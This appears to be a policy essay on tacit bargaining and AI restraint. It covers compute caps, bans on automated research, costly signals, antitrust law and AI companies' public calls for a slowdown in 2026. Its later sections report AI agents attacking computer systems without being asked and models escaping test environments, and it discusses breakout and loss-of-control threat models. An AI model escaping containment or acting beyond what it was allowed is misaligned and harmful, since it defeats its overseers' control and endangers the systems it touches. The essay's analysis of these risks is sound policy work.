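"No AI" would not work as "no gas" did, because people disagree about what counts as AI, and armies use it for maintenance and logistics as well as for weapons. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a ban to a promise by nineteenth-century states not to use industrial technology in war. A workable limit would have to cover a specific use, preferably one that an outsider can observe.

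That may mean banning more than the thing that causes the worry. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article adapted from the report, Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that attack people. A drone that picks its own targets can look just like one that a person steers, so states could ban all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. The article keeps the comparison with gas but does not credit Schelling for it.

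The most discussed limit on AI companies is a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap has the same weakness as a limit on the size of atomic bombs, since no number except zero stands out. But a law can make one number stand out, much as the Geneva Protocol made the ban on gas stand out. The EU's AI Act already singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and rivals might settle on that figure simply because it exists.

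Even a prominent number would become a weaker limit over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to recognise images to a given standard halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a developer could reach the same standard three years later with a sixteenth of the computing power. A cap would therefore have to keep falling to restrain the same abilities, and rivals who do not talk would have to guess each new figure. A cap on training also does little about models that already exist, because running or adapting them takes far less computing power.

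A ban on automated AI research would be a qualitative limit, since it concerns who does the work rather than how much computing the work uses. It seems closer to "no gas" than a computing limit does, but it is also hard to define. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that AI systems already help to develop their successors. "No gas" required armies to leave a weapon unused, whereas this limit would require developers either to give up tools they rely on or to agree on how much help is too much. If an AI system designs and runs an experiment and a person approves it, one company might call the research automated and another might not, so developers would again be arguing about degree.

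A company could also break this limit by accident if a few employees gave their AI tools too much freedom. Such accidents can lead to retaliation, as one did in the Second World War. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. A company is much less likely to exceed a large training cap by accident.

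A computing cap is easier to keep and to observe than a ban on automated research, but the ban would still be meaningful after a few years of progress. Neither is as good a limit as Schelling's "no gas". A halt to all new training of leading models would come closer because it allows none, but rivals would still have to agree on which models count as leading and when an update counts as new training.

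### What a rival can see and believe

Restraint that depends on reciprocity works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Such violations are hard to detect when they involve software, because a state could let inspectors examine a weapon's program and then install a different one after they left. Chips are easier to count, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model, so monitoring that missed a few could still catch the largest projects.

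Patell and Guest ask whether a state can also make its intentions believable. They use "restraint" to mean something narrower than a slowdown. In their scenario, the United States may gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI, and its adversaries may consider attacking first to prevent this. To reassure them, the United States would have to show that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. The table lists four kinds of costly signal it might send.

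| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems obey published rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The continuing expense of that work | An aggressive state would pay it too |
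| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips placed in another country, which could seize them | The gains from dominance may exceed any cost it would accept |

Sunk and installment costs are especially weak signals here. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack, so its willingness to bear these costs reveals little. The other two signals can change what the state wants to do later, but a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the state far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government that sincerely promises restraint is replaced or changes its mind. In a footnote, they credit Schelling with the idea that a state can sometimes gain leverage over its opponent by giving up some of its own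 options.

These difficulties are greatest if adversaries are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would abuse it. If they doubt either, a modest signal may be enough to keep them from attacking.

A reciprocal slowdown requires less trust in the other side's future intentions, because each side can resume when the other does. But each side must know that the other has no secret project. Patell and Guest note that ruling out hidden AI systems might require monitoring large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Rivals relying only on outside observation could rule out little more than the largest projects.

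### Whether AI allows a breakout that nuclear weapons did not

Schelling's Nobel lecture has led some people to hope that countries could restrain AI as they have restrained the use of nuclear weapons. Both technologies are so expensive that only a few organisations can build the most powerful versions, and those organisations depend on governments, investors or the public. Public distrust helped create a taboo against using nuclear weapons, and it could do the same for AI. On this view, a model's size might serve as the bright line.

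But the nuclear taboo was against using the weapons, and both superpowers kept building them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, quotes two writers who think this difference defeats the analogy. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a state that fell months behind in AI might never catch up, so the temptation to break out of any agreement would be too great. Hunter Ash added in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act. If a rival built one in secret and controlled it, the other side could not retaliate.

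The strongest form of this objection is that cheating could remove the threat of punishment that makes reciprocal restraint work. In the repeated game from the previous section, restraint with perfect monitoring required at least a 25% chance of another round. If the payoff from cheating once were 1,000 instead of 60, the required chance would rise to about 97%. Even that figure assumes the victim could still punish the cheat afterwards, which a successful breakout might prevent.

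The essay argues that restraint does not require retaliation if building a superintelligence is dangerous enough for the builder. In its model, a country that builds alone either wins the race or loses control of its AI, and losing control is a disaster for everyone. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building alone is a mistake when the chance of losing control is above 10%. If the disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a country whose rival has paused is not about to lose. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both sides prefer to pause together but each will build if it expects the other to.

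This is a good answer to the claim that restraint can never be an equilibrium, but a weaker one to the fear of a secret project. In the same model, a country that expects its rival to build still does better by building too. If disaster is again nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of losing control is 20%, pausing is worthwhile only if a country is at least 44% sure that its rival has paused. If the chance is 12%, it must be at least 81% sure. A government that puts the chance at 5% will build regardless of what it believes about its rival, and its rival, knowing this, will build too.

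The case for restraint depends on governments agreeing that the danger is serious and having time to respond. A limit has to take effect well before a country could break out to a decisive lead, so that a rival can notice a violation and resume its own work in time. If automated research made progress very fast, a rival could see the violation and still have too little time to respond.

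## What AI companies' public moves in 2026 show

From June to November 2026, senior people at rival AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. Although they spoke openly, their exchange fits Schelling's definition of tacit bargaining because their communication was incomplete. The companies could answer each other within hours, but they could not check each other's promises, and antitrust law made a detailed agreement risky.

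### What each company offered

Anthropic began the exchange in June with an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. Quartz reported their argument that one company pausing alone would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation they thought necessary. A credible pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's conditional offer, in which Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic acknowledged that a pause would need rules for starting it, ending it and settling disputes, but the offer included none.

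In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures by 29 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement did not bind any company, but its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Each company could therefore see that senior people at its rivals were also worried about automated AI research. Focal points depend on common knowledge, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

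Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

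The replies came the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

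Giving evaluators access was a clear proposal that a rival could match immediately, and Altman did. But evaluators can only check whether companies are showing restraint, and what counted as restraint remained undefined. Amodei's essay gave no figure for how much slower development should be. Without one, "slower" gives rivals no obvious place to stop, because it is a matter of degree.

The exchange also revealed less about the companies' intentions than it seemed to. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If it is one, statements cannot provide that assurance, and they may not provide it even in a coordination game. In Myerson's game from the first section, even a player who intends to be aggressive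 gains by persuading the other to be friendly. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this difficulty in 1990. Similarly, a company that meant to keep racing would benefit if its rivals slowed down, so it too might call for a slowdown.

### Why antitrust law favours unspoken restraint

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the exchange of 12 September, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

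Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not a company's own decision to produce less. The Supreme Court explained how to separate the two in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused the large regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The court held that the complaint failed because it described only parallel conduct, which each company might have chosen for its own reasons. A complaint must include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and showing that rivals watched each other and acted alike is not enough.

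The subscribers have more evidence than the telephone customers had, since the chief executives answered each other in public. But the executives could agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to slow down their own companies. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety talks between companies, which suggests that he did not think he was already free to hold them. Altman's reply helps the plaintiffs more, because he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, though he could have meant work that OpenAI would do alone.

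Felstead uses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. If they sign an agreement, a court might treat it as a limit on output, which is usually illegal whatever its purpose. Contracts between each company and a shared auditor would carry a risk somewhere in between. A safety motive might not make an agreement legal, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding even though they argued that such bidding endangered the public.

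The law therefore pushes companies towards tacit restraint, but it also discourages much of what makes restraint reliable. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating would all help to prove that an agreement existed. Private talks, which came before many of the successful Cold War cases, would be risky for AI companies for the same reason.

Even a public offer to pause carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that the company would stop undercutting its rival if the rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted. "We will pause if you do" has a similar form, although a court might see a safety measure differently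 from a price.

### Whether one company should pause first

A company that wants to avoid an agreement could stop and see whether others follow. The writer Scott Alexander criticised one version of this idea in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Alexander used it for the view that companies worried about AI should stop, and their employees should quit, whatever their rivals do.

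*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. In that case, Alexander argues, a good outcome may depend on the more careful companies being ahead, which they cannot be if they have stopped. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is uncertain but replies that one can support a pause while preparing for its failure. He also suggests, though he is unsure, that moderate forms of unilateral stopping might help even if the race continues.

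Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues against the alternative, in which, as he describes it, the careful companies would race ahead, pause together when AI was about to become dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. He objects that this is hard to distinguish from what less careful people already propose, because everybody in the race can believe that they should win it. This also matters for tacit bargaining because, to a rival, a company that is racing now in order to pause later looks just like one that will never pause. The plan also needs the careful companies to recognise the same moment as the time to pause, so it only postpones the coordination problem.

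In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a different policy, a conditional pause. A company stops its frontier training, moves staff to safety and product work, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. This answers part of Anthropic's June argument, since the company risks only the ground it loses during the pause. But the pause has to last long enough for rivals to notice, decide and stop. Rivals can wait out a short pause, and one of several months may use up the company's whole lead, since the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart.

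Irving would let the company define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition later to suit others. That makes a pause easier to start but harder for other companies to copy. Schelling had the same doubt about selective limits on nuclear testing.

Irving also concedes that a conditional pause may be no easier to get a company to accept than an unconditional one. A conditional pause requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he doubts that companies usually do that.

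The events of autumn 2026 support Schelling. Suppose Anthropic had begun a conditional pause on 12 September. Within about two weeks of that date, OpenAI did announce that it was pausing training, because its agents had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic could have taken this as a sign that OpenAI was following its lead. But a pause to fix a fault ends when the fault is fixed, whatever a rival does.

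Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI will hold back for as long as Anthropic does. It expects OpenAI to announce a pause 90% of the time if it is following Anthropic's lead, and 50% of the time if it isn't, because of OpenAI's own safety problems. An announcement would then raise Anthropic's confidence that OpenAI is following from 50% to only 64%. In the stag hunt from the previous section, 64% would justify pausing if the chance of losing control of the AI were 20%, which required 44% confidence, but not if it were 12%, which required 81%. If evaluators could explain the reasons for a pause well enough to cut the rate of misleading announcements from 50% to 5%, an announcement would raise Anthropic's confidence to 95%. Evaluators who confirmed only that training had stopped would help much less.

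### What the companies did

Heath (2026) reported the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Fortune reported the second pause. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

| 2026 | Decision | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | Its agents had escaped again |
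| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of OpenAI's own safety standards |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January | It wanted a higher standard of safety |

A rival's restraint is not among these reasons. The first pause cannot have been a response to the September exchange, because it came earlier. In November, both companies released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

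Progress had also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR also calculated from OpenAI's published figures that pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. These findings rule out a slowdown by the companies over the year as a whole. They are weaker evidence about the autumn, because they cover many months before September and don't show how fast the companies would have gone otherwise.

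Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is the best candidate for restraint. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, and later still if the company's safety work was not good enough by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. But its length depends on Anthropic's own progress and not on what OpenAI or Google does, so it is not reciprocal restraint as announced. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with the offer in June.

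Outsiders also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might simply have reached a natural break between training runs. But a natural break would not as easily explain why Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

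Amodei's essay also contained a limit that a rival could copy. He proposed a law under which a significantly more capable model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times as long as the pretraining delay.

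The waiting period is closer to a qualitative limit than "slower" is, although a company would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Schelling had hoped a single proposal might settle the matter, but each company proposed a different limit, so neither proposal could do so.

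### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign of tacit restraint would be a sequence of moves in which one company holds back, a second soon accepts a similar limit without a safety failure of its own to explain it, and one resumes when the other does. If OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait, that would be especially strong evidence, because it would have no independent reason to choose 14 days.

Even matching limits could have a cause other than reciprocal restraint. Amodei believes that Anthropic already influences its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. A company that copies a practice to attract staff may keep it even if Anthropic drops it, so this is not reciprocal restraint. Mowshowitz adds,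 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Anthropic also draws its rivals into racing faster by trying to lead.

Nothing the companies have announced so far fits the sequence. The public promises to admit evaluators come closest, but they were explicit and did not slow anybody down. This is only weak evidence that tacit restraint is absent, because the lawsuit gives every company a reason to present a slowdown as its own decision. If two companies were holding back because of each other, their lawyers would probably advise them to give the kinds of reasons in the table.

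Better evidence of unspoken restraint would have to come from internal records, or from a company making a sacrifice that would make sense only if its rivals followed. Courts also look for such sacrifices when they decide whether parallel behaviour conceals an agreement, so a company that convincingly showed its rivals that it was holding back might strengthen an antitrust case against itself.
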